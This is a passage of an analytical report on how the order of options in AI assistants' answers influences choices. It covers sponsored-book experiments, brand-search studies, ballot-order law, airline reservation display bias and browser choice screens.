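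Of the 403 people in this group, 108 chose a sponsored book, or 26.8%. If position made no difference, the figure would be about 20%. First place had an advantage of 6.8 points over an equal share, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 11.2 points, and 8.5 points over the average of the other four places. Both figures are larger than most ballot estimates, though the margin of error is wide enough to include them.

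On the search page, which showed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which is not clearly above chance. The 4.4-point gap between the chat and search groups could be due to chance, so these results don't show that order matters in a chat but not in a search. The layouts also differed, since a sponsored book on the search page could be second and had more competing books in view.

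Participants almost never noticed the placement. In the chat group, 10.7% said they had seen some bias, and most of the books they pointed to were not sponsored. Average accuracy was 3.6%, counting everyone who noticed nothing as zero. But there was very little to notice, because someone who sees an ordinary book at the front of a carousel can't tell whether it is there by merit, by chance or because somebody paid.

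### How well the experiment isolates position

The experiment had no group that saw the five books in a shuffled order, but this matters little for measuring the advantage of first place. Whichever book someone would have picked anyway, the program had a one-in-five chance of marking it as sponsored. The 20% baseline therefore holds even if some books were much better than others, and a good result for the first book can't be due to its quality.

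A shuffled group would still have helped with other questions. The experiment can't show whether the last card also gained from its position, or whether the second did better than the fourth. It also doesn't show whether people chose the first card because they were satisficing, because they took its position as a sign of quality, or because they never swiped to the others.

The 6.8 points could include an effect of emphasis as well as position. The assistant's instructions allowed it to mention particular books in its message as well as in the carousel, so if it tended to mention the first one, that book would have received extra attention. The instructions also told it to ignore which book was sponsored, so it had no reason to favour that book except for its position.

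The stakes were real but low. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, although the researchers later had to pay them its price instead. Before that, everyone could swap the book for a dollar. Only 30.3% of the chat group kept their book, which cost $7.40 on average, so most apparently didn't want it very much. The effect might be smaller for a traveller choosing a phone plan they will pay for every month.

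### What persuasion added

In another group, Salvi and colleagues told the assistant to push the sponsored book and write its own descriptions, and 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book. The sponsored book was first in this group too, so the increase of 34.4 points over the neutral group comes from wording on top of position and is about five times the advantage of first place alone. With a "Sponsored" label, the share was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

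The models praised the sponsored books, and their descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average. They were also far more likely to attach caveats to the other books or describe them flatly. People chose the sponsored book more often when the model used these tactics more, but this is only a correlation, because the model adapted its tactics to each person.

Even when the researchers told the assistant to be subtle, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book. The results didn't differ significantly between the five models in any group. An operator that wants to sell a particular plan therefore has a much more effective way to do so than listing it first. An auditor who checks only the order of the plans would miss most of the influence.

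No group saw the assistant promote a book lower in the list. If it had praised the third book and described the first one neutrally, the praise might have been nearly as effective, or some people might have picked the first book before reaching the third. Real answers are often arranged in this way, with several options listed and one from the middle recommended.

### Brands in ordinary conversations

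Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied what people do after an assistant names a brand. They used a panel of volunteers in two English-speaking countries who share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If an answer names Garmin, for example, the researchers can check whether the person searches Google for Garmin in the next seven days.

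People search for brands for many reasons, so the researchers compared that week with the same person's weeks starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. They left out anyone who had searched for the brand in the week just before the answer. After a mention, 5.3% of people searched for the brand, compared with about 3.2% in the earlier weeks, a rise of 2.1 percentage points.

The rise was 2.1 points for the first brand in an answer, 2.0 for the second and 2.5 for brands in third place or later. Iannelli and Ai conclude that being named matters but place in the list doesn't. If first place had the advantage it had in the book experiment, the first brand should show the largest rise.

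However, nobody randomised the order of the brands, so brands listed first may differ from brands listed third in ways that hide an effect of order. Fame could be one such difference, since people might not need to search for a brand they know well. But the study found no reliable link between a brand's fame and the size of the rise, which makes that explanation less likely.

The bigger problem is that the comparison pools all kinds of mentions. Most were passing references, such as a note that the user can pay with Samsung Pay, and fewer than one in ten were recommendations. A brand mentioned alone in an answer also counts as first. If first place added two points for recommended brands and nothing for passing mentions, and recommendations were equally common in every place, the pooled figure for first place would rise by less than 0.2 points. The three published figures already differ by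 more than that, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The comparison could therefore easily miss an advantage for the first item in a list of recommendations.

Both authors work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells this kind of measurement. The company has an interest in showing that being named in an answer brings customers, but no obvious interest in showing that position in the answer doesn't matter. This conflict of interest therefore casts more doubt on the first finding than on the second. The authors keep the panel's size secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check how many people either finding is based on.

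### From brands to products

Iannelli and Ai (2026) published a second study, *Straight to the Product*, in November. It covered visits to product pages at twenty large online shops by people who hadn't been to the shop in the past week. Visits to a product's page rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day of an answer that named that specific product.

The researchers also checked whether people were just visiting popular products. On days when someone opened a product page at the shop, they viewed a product from their own answer 44% of the time. When the researchers substituted a similar answer given to someone else, the figure was 1.5%. This is good evidence that the visits are connected to the answer each person received, although someone who already wanted a certain watch might have steered the conversation towards it.

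Answers that quoted a price led to 0.93 more visits per 100 answers. Whether the assistant named one product or several made no detectable difference. The measure counts a visit to any product in the answer, so it doesn't show whether the products in a longer list shared the visits equally.

Iannelli and Ai call for an experiment that randomises which of several suitable products the assistant names, which would test the effect of being named at all. To test the effect of order, the assistant would have to name the same products every time and randomise only their sequence. Visits are rare, so this experiment would need many answers. If first place raised a product's visits from 0.5 to 0.7 per 100 answers, the experiment would need about 23,000 answers with each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with a popular assistant could collect these quickly, but a university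 laboratory could not.

### Position compared with inclusion and wording

Data from the same panel can be used to roughly compare position with the other two influences. Among people with no recent contact with a brand, searches for it rose by 4.3 points after a recommendation and 1.8 points after a passing mention. After answers that recommended a brand, searches for it rose by 4.4 points, compared with 0.6 points for rival brands that the assistant could have named but didn't. These gaps may partly reflect what the user already had in mind.

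Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. They randomised whether a page had an AI summary and whether the summary appeared at the top or in the middle. Each summary stressed either benefits or harms. A summary moved people's attitudes towards its side by about 0.39 points on the rating scale. Putting it at the top instead of the middle made a difference of about 0.20 points.

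In scale points, position had about half the effect of presence. The paper's measure of explained variation exaggerates this gap (0.052 for presence, 0.004 for position) because it grows with the square of the difference. Presence affected both what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but position had no significant effect on either.

| What changed | Study | Difference | Randomised? |
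|---|---|---|---|
| Position: first card or an equal share | Salvi and colleagues | 6.8 points | Yes |
| Position: brand named first or third and later | Iannelli and Ai | −0.4 points | No |
| Position: summary at the top or in the middle | Xu and colleagues | 0.20 scale points | Yes |
| Inclusion: brand named or left out | Iannelli and Ai | 3.8 points | No |
| Inclusion: summary or none | Xu and colleagues | 0.39 scale points | Yes |
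| Wording: persuasive or neutral | Salvi and colleagues | 34.4 points | Yes |
| Wording: recommendation or passing mention | Iannelli and Ai | 2.5 points | No |

The studies measured different outcomes, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. Position has the smallest effect in each study. The book experiment probably overstates the usual role of wording, because the researchers told the assistant to push one book hard. Position would matter more if an assistant were trying to describe four phone plans fairly.

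Wording and inclusion may also affect what people spend. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people €15 to buy clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. A version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them to pricier items raised spending by more than a euro. Buyers rated the products no higher. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending to the established brands the chatbots showed and to the chatbots' product descriptions. They randomised the tool, not the brands or descriptions, so their evidence for this explanation is indirect.

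### Why order might matter less in a chat

Order could matter less when an assistant's answer lists only a few items, since people can compare four or five more easily than twenty. But a short list isn't enough to remove the effect, because first place still helped in the book carousel, which had only five cards.

Reasons and stated recommendations are more promising explanations. In the neutral carousel, only the order might have hinted at which book the assistant preferred. If an answer says that plan D has the cheapest calls from abroad and is the best choice for this traveller, the reader doesn't have to guess the assistant's preference from the plan's position. The large effect of persuasive wording shows that people respond to what an assistant writes about an option, but not that they then ignore the order. Testing that would require varying the wording and the order together.

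Follow-up questions might also reduce the advantage of first place. Participants in the book experiment could ask for other books, but the assistant put a sponsored one first in each new carousel, so first place still had an advantage. That advantage might have been larger if participants couldn't ask for other books, or smaller if they had asked about books further down.

Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the flat result in the brand study. The researchers counted searches for a week, and people might forget the order by then, but about three quarters of the week's rise in searches (1.6 points) came within 24 hours. In the product study, half of the first visits to a shop after a specific-product answer came within 19 minutes.

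What the researchers counted may matter more than when they counted it. A person can choose only one book, but someone who reads about Garmin, Coros and Polar can search for all three, then buy the one listed first. Searches would rise equally for each brand, even though the order could have influenced the purchase. The panel records no purchases, so it can't rule this out.

The one good experiment on lists of options used cards with neutral descriptions. It makes it plausible that the first option has a modest advantage in similar displays, such as the product cards in shopping answers. The brand study is too indirect to show that this advantage disappears in prose. No published experiment seems to have shuffled a complete written list of an assistant's recommendations and measured which one people choose.

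### Pros and cons

There also seems to be no experiment that reverses the pros and cons in an assistant's answer. The closest evidence is *First Impressions*, the experiment with AI summaries and user reviews. Its 278 participants gave a rating after each, so the researchers could measure how much each influenced them.

A summary moved ratings towards its own view by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and 0.4 when it came second. Nearly all of this difference came from negative summaries, which moved ratings by about 1.5 points when first and 0.6 when second. Positive summaries moved them by 0.3 and 0.2. People had already seen the seller's description of the product, which may have left little room for praise to raise ratings.

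If this carried over to a question about leaving a job, the cons would carry more weight at the start of the answer. In the trials with aspirin and tamoxifen, however, drawbacks carried more weight when people read them last. The belief-adjustment model also predicts recency when people revise their view after each item, as the raters did.

Repetition may explain the conflict. A summary that follows the reviews repeats what the reader already knows, so it may add little, whereas a drug's risks are new information even after its benefits. Pros and cons are more like a drug's benefits and risks, since the second set adds new information. That would favour recency, but this explanation is a guess until someone tests it with a list of pros and cons.

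The experiment by Xu and colleagues is less relevant because they moved a one-sided summary up or down a page of search results without changing the order of the arguments inside it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) is more relevant because its 122 participants read explanations of recommendations organised in four ways, with the conditions spread evenly over situations and trials. But its comprehension questions test whether readers understood an explanation, not whether its order changed their opinion.

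The order of arguments in an assistant's answer can therefore probably influence readers, but we can't reasonably predict whether it will favor the side presented first or last.

### Sources

Readers rarely open the sources in an AI answer, which limits the effect of the order in which they are listed. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it. People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary was present, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one.

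Suppose a summary cites three sources and the first gets every click. It would get one visit per 100 pages, compared with one per 300 if the three shared the clicks equally. The difference would affect readers on fewer than 1% of pages, but it would triple the first publisher's visitors.

People follow links to shops more often than citations. In the November study by Iannelli and Ai, after an assistant recommended a shop, 11% of visits to it came through the assistant's link. Among people who hadn't been to the shop in the past week, 27% of first arrivals came that way. Order could therefore matter more for these links than for citations, though most people still reached the shop another way, usually through a web search.

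Researchers have mostly had to base their expectations about citation order on older work on search engines. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), for example, cites models of attention and clicks in traditional search as a guide to how a citation's position may affect readers. The comparison is doubtful because people have to click a search result to get the information, while an AI answer already contains it.

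Click data also leaves out readers who see a familiar newspaper or a government site at the top of the sources and trust the answer more without opening anything. To detect this effect, researchers would have to shuffle the citations under an otherwise identical answer and ask readers how much they believe it. No such experiment seems to exist, so the effect of citation order on trust is unknown.

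## The case for a fixed rule of order

If being listed first brings a phone plan extra customers, the developer of an AI assistant has to decide how that plan is chosen. The developer can leave the choice to chance or apply the same rule to every answer, such as putting the best plan first or listing plans alphabetically.

Readers benefit when the first plan suits them, but each seller benefits when its own plan comes first, whether or not it suits anyone. A rule of order can therefore do readers no harm and still be unfair to three sellers out of four.

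### Six possible rules

Most entries in this table are inferences from how each rule works, because experiments have tested only a few of them.

| Rule | What a reader may infer about the first item | What gains |
|---|---|---|
| Merit order | The assistant recommends it | Options that do well on the chosen standard |
| Alphabetical order | Nothing, if the reader notices the alphabet | Names from early in the alphabet |
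| Chronological order | It is the newest, or the original | New products if the newest comes first, established ones if the oldest does |
| The user's own order | Nothing, since the user chose the order | Whatever the user thought of first |
| Benefits before risks | The assistant is in favour | Unclear, because experiments disagree |
| Strongest evidence first | Later points matter less | Options that researchers have studied a lot |

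Readers can easily recognise alphabetical order in a list of twenty names, but four names fall into that order by chance one time in 24, and few people would check. Someone who doesn't notice that the list is alphabetical may think the assistant prefers the first option.

Chronological order is sometimes also the order of merit. A traveller who has to arrive by noon may want flights in order of departure, and someone asking about current prices usually needs the newest source. But a phone plan's launch date has little to do with how good the plan is.

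Following the user's order is simple when the user asks about "plan C or plan A". Models may do this anyway, as they did with the columns of mutual-fund data. But the rule gives no order when the user names no plans, and that user probably knows least about them and is most open to an order effect. If people tend to name their favourite first, the rule gives it a further advantage.

Putting benefits before risks worked against the treatment in the trials with aspirin and tamoxifen, but in the experiment with AI summaries, what came first had more influence. A developer who always put benefits first might therefore bias every answer in the same direction without knowing which.

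Listing the strongest evidence first has a similar problem. Suppose an undecided reader, at 0.5 on the belief-adjustment scale, reads an argument in favour with strength 0.5 and one against with strength 0.2. In the model, the reader's final view is 0.60 if the strong argument comes first and 0.70 if it comes last. A rule meant to give strong evidence more weight could therefore give it less, unless readers stop before the weak argument. The rule also favours the option with the most research. An old drug with ten large trials would come before a new one with two, even if the new one works better.

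### The argument for merit order

The case for merit order has three premises:

1. Readers expect the best option to come first.
2. The assistant can put the best option first more often than chance would.
3. Some readers take the first option without comparing the rest, and they do better if it is the best one.

The conclusion is that more readers end up with the best option under merit order than under a random order.

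The first premise, about readers' expectations, has some indirect support. Economists who had received emails with sorted lists of papers for years still favoured the first paper when the lists were shuffled, although they may have had other reasons. But the conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone, since a reader who stops early out of laziness benefits just as much from a good first option. Readers' expectations matter more as an objection to other rules, such as alphabetical order, which can mislead people who assume that the best plan comes first.

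A simple model shows how large the benefit could be. Let d be the share of readers who take whatever comes first, while everyone else chooses as they would have done anyway. There are k options, and merit order puts the best one first with probability q. A random order puts it first with probability 1/k. Merit order therefore raises the share of readers who get the best option by

d(q − 1/k).

The book experiment suggests a value for d. In this model, d is the gap between first place's share and the average share of the other places, which was 8.5 points for books. Suppose 4,000 travellers see four phone plans, and the assistant puts the best plan first 70% of the time:

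- 8.5% of the travellers, or 340 people, take the first plan.
- In a random order, a quarter of those 340 get the best plan, which is 85 people.
- In merit order, 70% of them do, which is 238 people.
- The gain is 153 people, or 0.085 × (0.70 − 0.25) = 3.8 percentage points.

Even a perfect ranking would increase the gain to only 6.4 points. A ranking no better than chance would gain nothing, and one that put the best plan first only 10% of the time would leave readers 1.3 points worse off than they would be with a random order.

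The second premise therefore needs checking for each kind of request. An assistant that sorts plans by price should get nearly every list right if it has the correct prices. A ranking by overall suitability is harder to trust, because shuffling the options changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers. The best option also has to be on the list, which was not always the case in the Dutch election test.

The formula also assumes that d is the same under every rule. But merit order may teach people to rely on first place, which would raise d. Suppose people who compare all four plans pick the best one 80% of the time. If one of them stops comparing and trusts a ranking that is right 70% of the time, their chance of getting the best plan falls from 80% to 70%. To help that person, the assistant's ranking would have to be more accurate than their own judgment, not just better than chance.

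### Near ties and contested standards

How many people get the best plan matters less if the plans are nearly the same. Suppose the four plans cost the traveller €300, €310, €320 and €330 a year. A random first plan costs €315 on average. If merit order puts the cheapest plan first 70% of the time and the second cheapest first otherwise, the first plan costs €303 on average, so people who take it save an average of €12 compared with a random order. If the prices are €300, €301, €302 and €303, they save only €1.20.

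The effect on sellers doesn't shrink in the same way. If the assistant always puts the €300 plan first, that plan gets all 340 customers who choose by position, instead of the 85 it would get if the order were random. A difference of one euro a year is enough to bring it 255 extra customers out of 4,000.

One argument for ranking plans by merit is that sellers then have a reason to improve them, for example by cutting the price by two euros to win first place, whereas alphabetical order only gives sellers a reason to change their names. But this argument holds only if the ranking reflects real differences. When plans are nearly equal, a model may rank them by their order in its search results or by how familiar the brands are, and present the result as a judgment of quality.

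For some questions, people don't agree on what "best" means. Two voters can read the same manifestos and rank the parties in opposite orders without either making a mistake, so q has no single value. An assistant can partly avoid this problem by using the user's own standard. The traveller who makes many calls abroad has supplied one, but someone deciding whether to leave a job would have to explain how much pay they would give up for a shorter commute, and may not know.

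### Alphabetical order and the California ballot

A fixed convention is predictable, requires no judgment of quality, and lets anyone check the order. A reader can tell from one answer whether four plans are in alphabetical order, but to check a ranking by merit, they need to know the standard used and the facts about each plan. An operator that follows the alphabet also can't quietly move its own plan up the list.

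Alphabetical order gives only partial protection. Companies used to pick names like "AAA Plumbing" to come first in the phone book, and a phone company can rename a plan more easily than a politician can change a surname. The operator also still decides which four plans to include and whether to sort them by company name or plan name.

If names have nothing to do with quality, alphabetical order puts the best plan first about as often as a random order would, so readers as a group do as well with either. The main objection is that the extra customers who come from being listed first always go to the seller of plan A and never to the seller of plan D.

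California's highest court considered this objection in an election case. Santa Monica listed current officeholders first and the other candidates below them, with each group in alphabetical order. Two challengers for the city council, Renee Gould and Richard Palmer, sued before the April 1973 election. After a four-day trial, the lower court found that the first four places on the ballot brought extra votes. There was no time to print rotated ballots, so the court ordered a lottery, and the city appealed.

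In *Gould v. Grubb* (1975), Justice Tobriner wrote for a unanimous court that ruled against the city. He reasoned that if top places attract votes, reserving them for one class of candidates dilutes the votes of other candidates' supporters. In a close race, a candidate with fewer deliberate supporters could win. The city therefore had to show that its rule was necessary for a compelling public interest, a much harder test than showing that it was reasonable.

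The city argued that most voters were deciding whether to keep the incumbent, so putting that name first helped them find it. Tobriner answered that the ballot could simply label the incumbent. One argument in a supporting brief was that some candidate has to be listed first. He replied that rotating the names could largely remove the advantage of being first, and also that a government may not deliberately favour the re-election of incumbents.

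Alphabetical order had a better justification, because it helps voters find a name on a long ballot. Tobriner accepted that this reason was not irrational, but he doubted that speed in the voting booth was a compelling interest. The city could also speed up voting with the sample ballots it already sent out. The court struck down both rules because each gave a fixed class of candidates a lasting disadvantage. It accepted lotteries, which give everyone an equal chance of the top place, and called rotation the most equitable system without requiring it.

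The constitutional rule binds governments, and a phone company has no right to equal treatment comparable to a voter's, but the court's two practical questions also apply to an assistant. The first is whether the same parties lose every time. If millions of people use the assistant, the effect on a seller could be large, even though a traveller who sees one list can't notice it. The second is whether something else could serve the purpose of the order. An assistant could mark plan D as its recommendation wherever it appears in the list, just as a ballot can label an incumbent, although a label could influence readers more than first place does.

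Alphabetical order helps readers find names quickly in a long list, such as one of 50 countries, but hardly helps in a list of four phone plans. The objection about fairness doesn't apply to some lists, such as the bones of the hand, because their order doesn't affect anyone's business.

### How airlines ranked their own flights

The formula also shows why a company might prefer a biased ranking. Suppose an operator always puts its own plan first, and that plan is the best one for 10% of travellers. Compared with a random order, 51 fewer out of 4,000 travellers get the best plan, and the operator gains 255 customers. The operator therefore has a strong incentive to keep this ranking, and travellers may hardly notice the harm.

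Airlines had this incentive when they ran the computers that travel agents used. American Airlines began working with IBM on a reservation system in 1951, and by the mid-1970s agents across the United States could use the system, called SABRE, to book flights on most airlines. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), American's employees learned that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen even when it wasn't the best result for their search. The employees called their work on the display "screen science".

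One method was to rank flights by features that American's flights had, such as particular connecting points. Other methods were less subtle, and travel agents and competitors noticed that the first result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display, and the market share it brought, was the competitive reason for creating the system.

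Rival airlines couldn't easily avoid these screens. GAO's *Airline Computerized Reservation Systems* reports that in many metropolitan markets a single system, usually American's Sabre or United's Apollo, handled over 70% of booked revenue. A screen fit only about seven lines of flight information, according to the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997). The department noted that agents booked the first flight more often partly because it was likely to suit the customer best, and partly just because it was first.

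In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned reservation systems from ranking flights by which airline operated them. It also required the systems to disclose their sorting criteria on request. The systems' owners adapted in two ways.

The rule covered only a system's principal display, so some owners offered agents a second one that was still biased. The government later obtained agreements to stop this, and banned it in 1992.

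Criteria that looked neutral were harder to regulate. In one rulemaking, American asked the government to make other systems give less weight to elapsed time, the total journey time. American's internal documents showed that ranking by elapsed time tended to put its own flights lower. Regulators could hardly ban every criterion that suited some airlines better than others, because all criteria do, and they doubted that there was one best way to display flights. They also expected competition between systems for travel agents' business to limit abuses.

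By 1997 the Department of Transportation had decided that this was not enough. Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express had complained about Apollo, whose ranking relied heavily on how close a flight's departure was to the time the traveller requested. If a traveller asked for nine o'clock, a six-hour journey with a change of planes that left at 9:05 could appear above a four-hour, one-stop flight on a single plane that left at 9:40. This suited United and US Airways, two of Apollo's owners, because many of their passengers changed planes at hubs.

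Frontier Airlines complained instead that Apollo ranked connections within one airline above connections between two. At Denver, Frontier's jets competed with a commuter airline that flew propeller planes under United's code. Apollo treated a change from the commuter airline to United as a connection within one airline, so it ranked that change above one from Frontier to United. Many travel agents allegedly never found Frontier's flights.

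Apollo's criterion reflected travellers' general preference for staying with one airline, but it could give that preference more weight than travellers did. The department therefore required each system to offer at least one display that didn't use the criterion. It also required every display to make elapsed time a significant factor in selecting flights or to give single-plane flights priority over connections. But it postponed a broader proposal to require every display to use criteria rationally related to consumers' preferences.

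An assistant's operator could use the same method with phone plans. If the operator owns plan D, which has cheap roaming but a high monthly price, it can define merit as the cost of calls from abroad. That standard is sensible for the traveller but poor for someone who rarely leaves home. A rule against favouring the operator's own brand would not prevent this, because brand is not one of the ranking criteria.

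### The airline rules now

The American rules on airline reservation systems lapsed after the airlines sold the systems. The Department of Transportation concluded in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) that the main reason for regulation had gone, and it let the ban on biased displays end on July 31, 2004. It recognised that an independent system might still bias its displays in favour of airlines that paid. One industry consultant, quoted by FlightGlobal, predicted that "pay for position" would creep into the US market.

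In 2016, the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* introduced a narrower rule that prohibited undisclosed bias based on the airline's identity. Under the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), a flight search tool may give certain airlines preferential treatment if it displays a notice of this at the top of each page of results. In a list, it must also rank the flights that best fit the user's chosen criteria, such as lowest fare or fewest stops, above the others, which is merit order by the user's standard. The tool can still use its own default criteria as long as they aren't deceptive, so the rule leaves some room for screen science.

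The European Union has had a code of conduct for reservation systems since 1989 and last revised it in 2009. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the code and extend neutral display to consumer services that compare trains, buses, ships and flights. By default, these services would have to rank journeys by one or more listed criteria, such as final price, travel time, emissions, departure time and accessibility. They could rank by the operator's identity only if the user asked.

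The proposal is also stricter about payment than the American rule. A consumer service could accept money for a prominent place, but it could show that ranking only if the user requested it, and it would have to label the paid offers. The service would still choose the default from the permitted criteria, but users could re-sort the journeys by any of them, which limits what a company gains from a default that favours it. The proposal dates from May 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council decide on it jointly, according to the Parliament's *Multimodal booking* (2026).

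It is unclear how these rules would apply to an AI assistant. The American rule covers airlines and ticket agents. In 2004 the Department of Transportation reasoned that reservation systems were ticket agents because they took an active part in sales, while firms that only supplied information were not. The rule might therefore cover an assistant that books flights but not one that only lists them. The European Commission would include services that send users to another site to buy a ticket, but exempt search engines and small and medium-sized companies.

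### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers also publish norms for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under the December 2025 Model Spec, models should describe significant views on a disputed question fairly and should not steer users through selective emphasis or omission. They also should not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own.

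Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, but to avoid false balance when the evidence is clear. It says selective emphasis can be a form of deception, and it asks Claude not to give Anthropic's interests special weight when advising people.

Neither of these versions sets a general rule for the order of a list, though their principles do rule out some orders. Secretly putting the developer's own product first and letting users take that as a recommendation would be hard to reconcile with either document. Ordering by merit fits both documents when the user has supplied a standard and the options clearly differ. But when four plans are about equally good, or an answer gives three pros and three cons of leaving a job, a model could follow either document closely and still put any of them first.

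## The case for randomising the order

When four phone plans suit a traveller about equally well, merit gives no reason to put plan A first, and alphabetical order puts it there every time. A developer could draw the order by chance instead. The argument for doing so goes like this:

1. The items have equal claims to first place.
2. Position changes some readers' choices, so first place is worth something.
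3. Every fixed rule gives that advantage to the same items each time, for reasons unrelated to their claims.
4. If several parties have equal claims to something that only one can have, each should get an equal chance of it.

Each item should therefore have an equal chance of each place.

### Testing the premises

If anyone has a claim to first place in a list of phone plans, it is the companies that sell them. Arguments can have people behind them too, so if an assistant always opens with one party's case on a disputed law, the other party has grounds to complain. But nobody is wronged if advice about leaving a job covers pay before the commute.

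For a random order to be fair, the sellers' claims to first place must also be equal by some standard. If plan D costs this traveller €60 a year less than the others, its seller has a better claim. Giving every seller an equal chance of coming first would then be unfair to that seller and unhelpful to the traveller.

The evidence for the second premise is strongest where people pick one option, as in the book experiment, and weakest for lists such as a packing list. If a developer wrongly accepts this premise and shuffles a list whose order has no effect, the shuffle achieves nothing but does little harm, unless it has other drawbacks.

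The third premise is true of alphabetical order and launch dates. It is less clearly true of the user's own order, which no seller controls, although famous brands probably gain from it. A rule can also treat everybody equally over time without using chance. For example, an assistant could rotate the options, starting with plan A on Mondays, plan B on Tuesdays and so on.

This matters for the fourth premise because only one plan can be first in a single answer, but across a million answers an operator can divide the first places equally among the plans. The argument therefore supports rotation at least as well as a lottery. A lottery is mainly useful when the operator can't easily keep track of which plan is due to go first.

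### One million readers

Suppose a million people see four equally good options, and 3% of them take whatever comes first while the rest divide evenly among the four.

| Order | Choices for A | Choices for B, C and D | Readers who choose by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 272,500 | 242,500 each | 30,000 |
| Random for each reader | About 250,000 | About 250,000 each | 30,000 |

The fixed order gives A 30,000 more choices than each of its rivals. The random order removes that gap, but 30,000 readers still choose by position. About a quarter of them would have picked the same option anyway, so under either order roughly 22,500 people choose something they otherwise wouldn't have.

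Randomising treats sellers more fairly, and those people lose nothing by it if the options are equally good. If one option is better, though, fewer of them will get it than with a good ranking. By the merit-order formula, a ranking that put the best option first 70% of the time would bring it to 13,500 more of these readers than a random order would.

Randomisation suits surveys and elections better than it suits advice. *SurveyMan* (2014) presents a programming language for questionnaires whose software shuffles answer options by default, and describes this as eliminating order bias. It does so in the totals, which are what a pollster needs. But someone who asks an assistant for help sees one list and makes one choice, so they don't benefit from other readers being biased in other directions.

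Randomising the order of arguments can be uncomfortable. In the aspirin example, 80% of patients agree to treatment with one order and 64% with the other. Shuffling would produce an overall rate of 72%, but each patient's decision would still depend partly on which order they happened to get. A different layout would help patients more if it could reduce the order effect itself.

### One lottery, rotation or a fresh draw

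An operator can draw one order for everybody, rotate the options, or draw again for each reader. In the million-reader case, these methods distribute the 30,000 position-driven choices differently:

| Method | Who gets the 30,000 choices | What the system has to store |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery for everybody | One option gets them all | The winning order |
| Rotation | About 7,500 go to each option | Whose turn is next |
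| A fresh draw for each reader | About 7,500 go to each option | Nothing |

A single lottery gives every option the same chance of being listed first, but only the option drawn first gets the benefit of that position. California uses a single lottery for local contests and adds rotation only for statewide offices. Ho and Imai estimate that ballot order might have changed the winner in up to 12% of the primary races they studied, so a lottery without rotation could decide a close race.

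The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) nevertheless recommends starting with one randomly ordered alphabet for a whole state and treats rotation as something officials can work towards. Its reasons are practical. Drawing lots separately for each contest takes more work, and if each county holds its own draw, voters in the same district see different ballots. With one alphabet, officials have fewer versions to proofread and audit, and they can publish the order in advance, though they should wait until the deadline for candidates to enter has passed.

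The guide also describes a simpler method, which keeps the normal alphabet but starts it at a random letter. This doesn't give every candidate an equal chance of being listed first. Among the guide's sample candidates (Cohen, Garcia, Li, Tawa and Williams), Tawa comes first if the draw produces any of the eight letters from M to T, a 31% chance, while Williams comes first only with U, V or W, a 12% chance. North Carolina also draws whether the alphabet runs backwards. If it runs backwards half the time, the five candidates' chances range from 17% to 25%. A fully shuffled alphabet would give each of them a 20% chance.

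An assistant has no ballots to print, so it can draw a new random order for each reader with almost no extra work. With many readers, this gives nearly the same result as rotation. With only 40 readers and four plans, random draws could easily put one plan first 14 times and another six times, whereas rotation would put each first ten times. But rotation needs a shared count across separate conversations.

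Simple rotation also keeps most of the same options next to each other. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, plan B comes straight after plan A in three of the four. If A is unusually attractive, B may suffer from the comparison more than C does. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this, because each plan still appears once in each position but also comes directly after every other plan once.

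### Browser choice screens

In January 2009 the European Commission accused Microsoft of illegally tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows, which ran on about 90% of personal computers. Microsoft offered to show European users a screen for choosing a browser. It proposed listing the browsers in two groups, each in alphabetical order.

Many of those consulted about Microsoft's browser choice screen objected that a preset order would favour the browsers on the left and in the middle, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009 relating to a proceeding under Article 102* (2009). Ordering the five leading browsers by company name (Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera) would have put Microsoft's in the middle. Microsoft agreed to randomise the order within each group. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said the new design minimised any risk of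 bias towards Microsoft's browser, according to Out-Law's *Commission drops Microsoft Commission case after further browser ballot assurances*. The screen went live in 2010, and Microsoft promised a random order in *The Browser Choice Screen for Europe*, but the first version of the shuffle was faulty.

The order was only partly random. The 12 browsers qualified by number of users, and the five most popular appeared before the user scrolled. The European Commission feared that too many options would put people off choosing.

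*Can browser choice screens be effective?* (Akesson, Luca and colleagues, 2023) tested newer screens with 12,060 people in Germany, Spain and Poland. Participants set up a simulated Android phone or Windows computer, and most had to choose a browser from a screen showing either five or 12. The 12-browser screens shuffled the top five and the next seven separately, as planned in the study's preregistration, *The effect of active choice screens on users' choice*.

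The next table comes from the order results Mozilla published with the experiment. Each column shows the results for one browser in each of the top four places, so the rows don't add up to 100%. Samsung Internet was the pre-set browser on the phone and Edge on the computer.

| Place | Chrome | Firefox | Samsung Internet or Edge | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62.9% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 5.6% |
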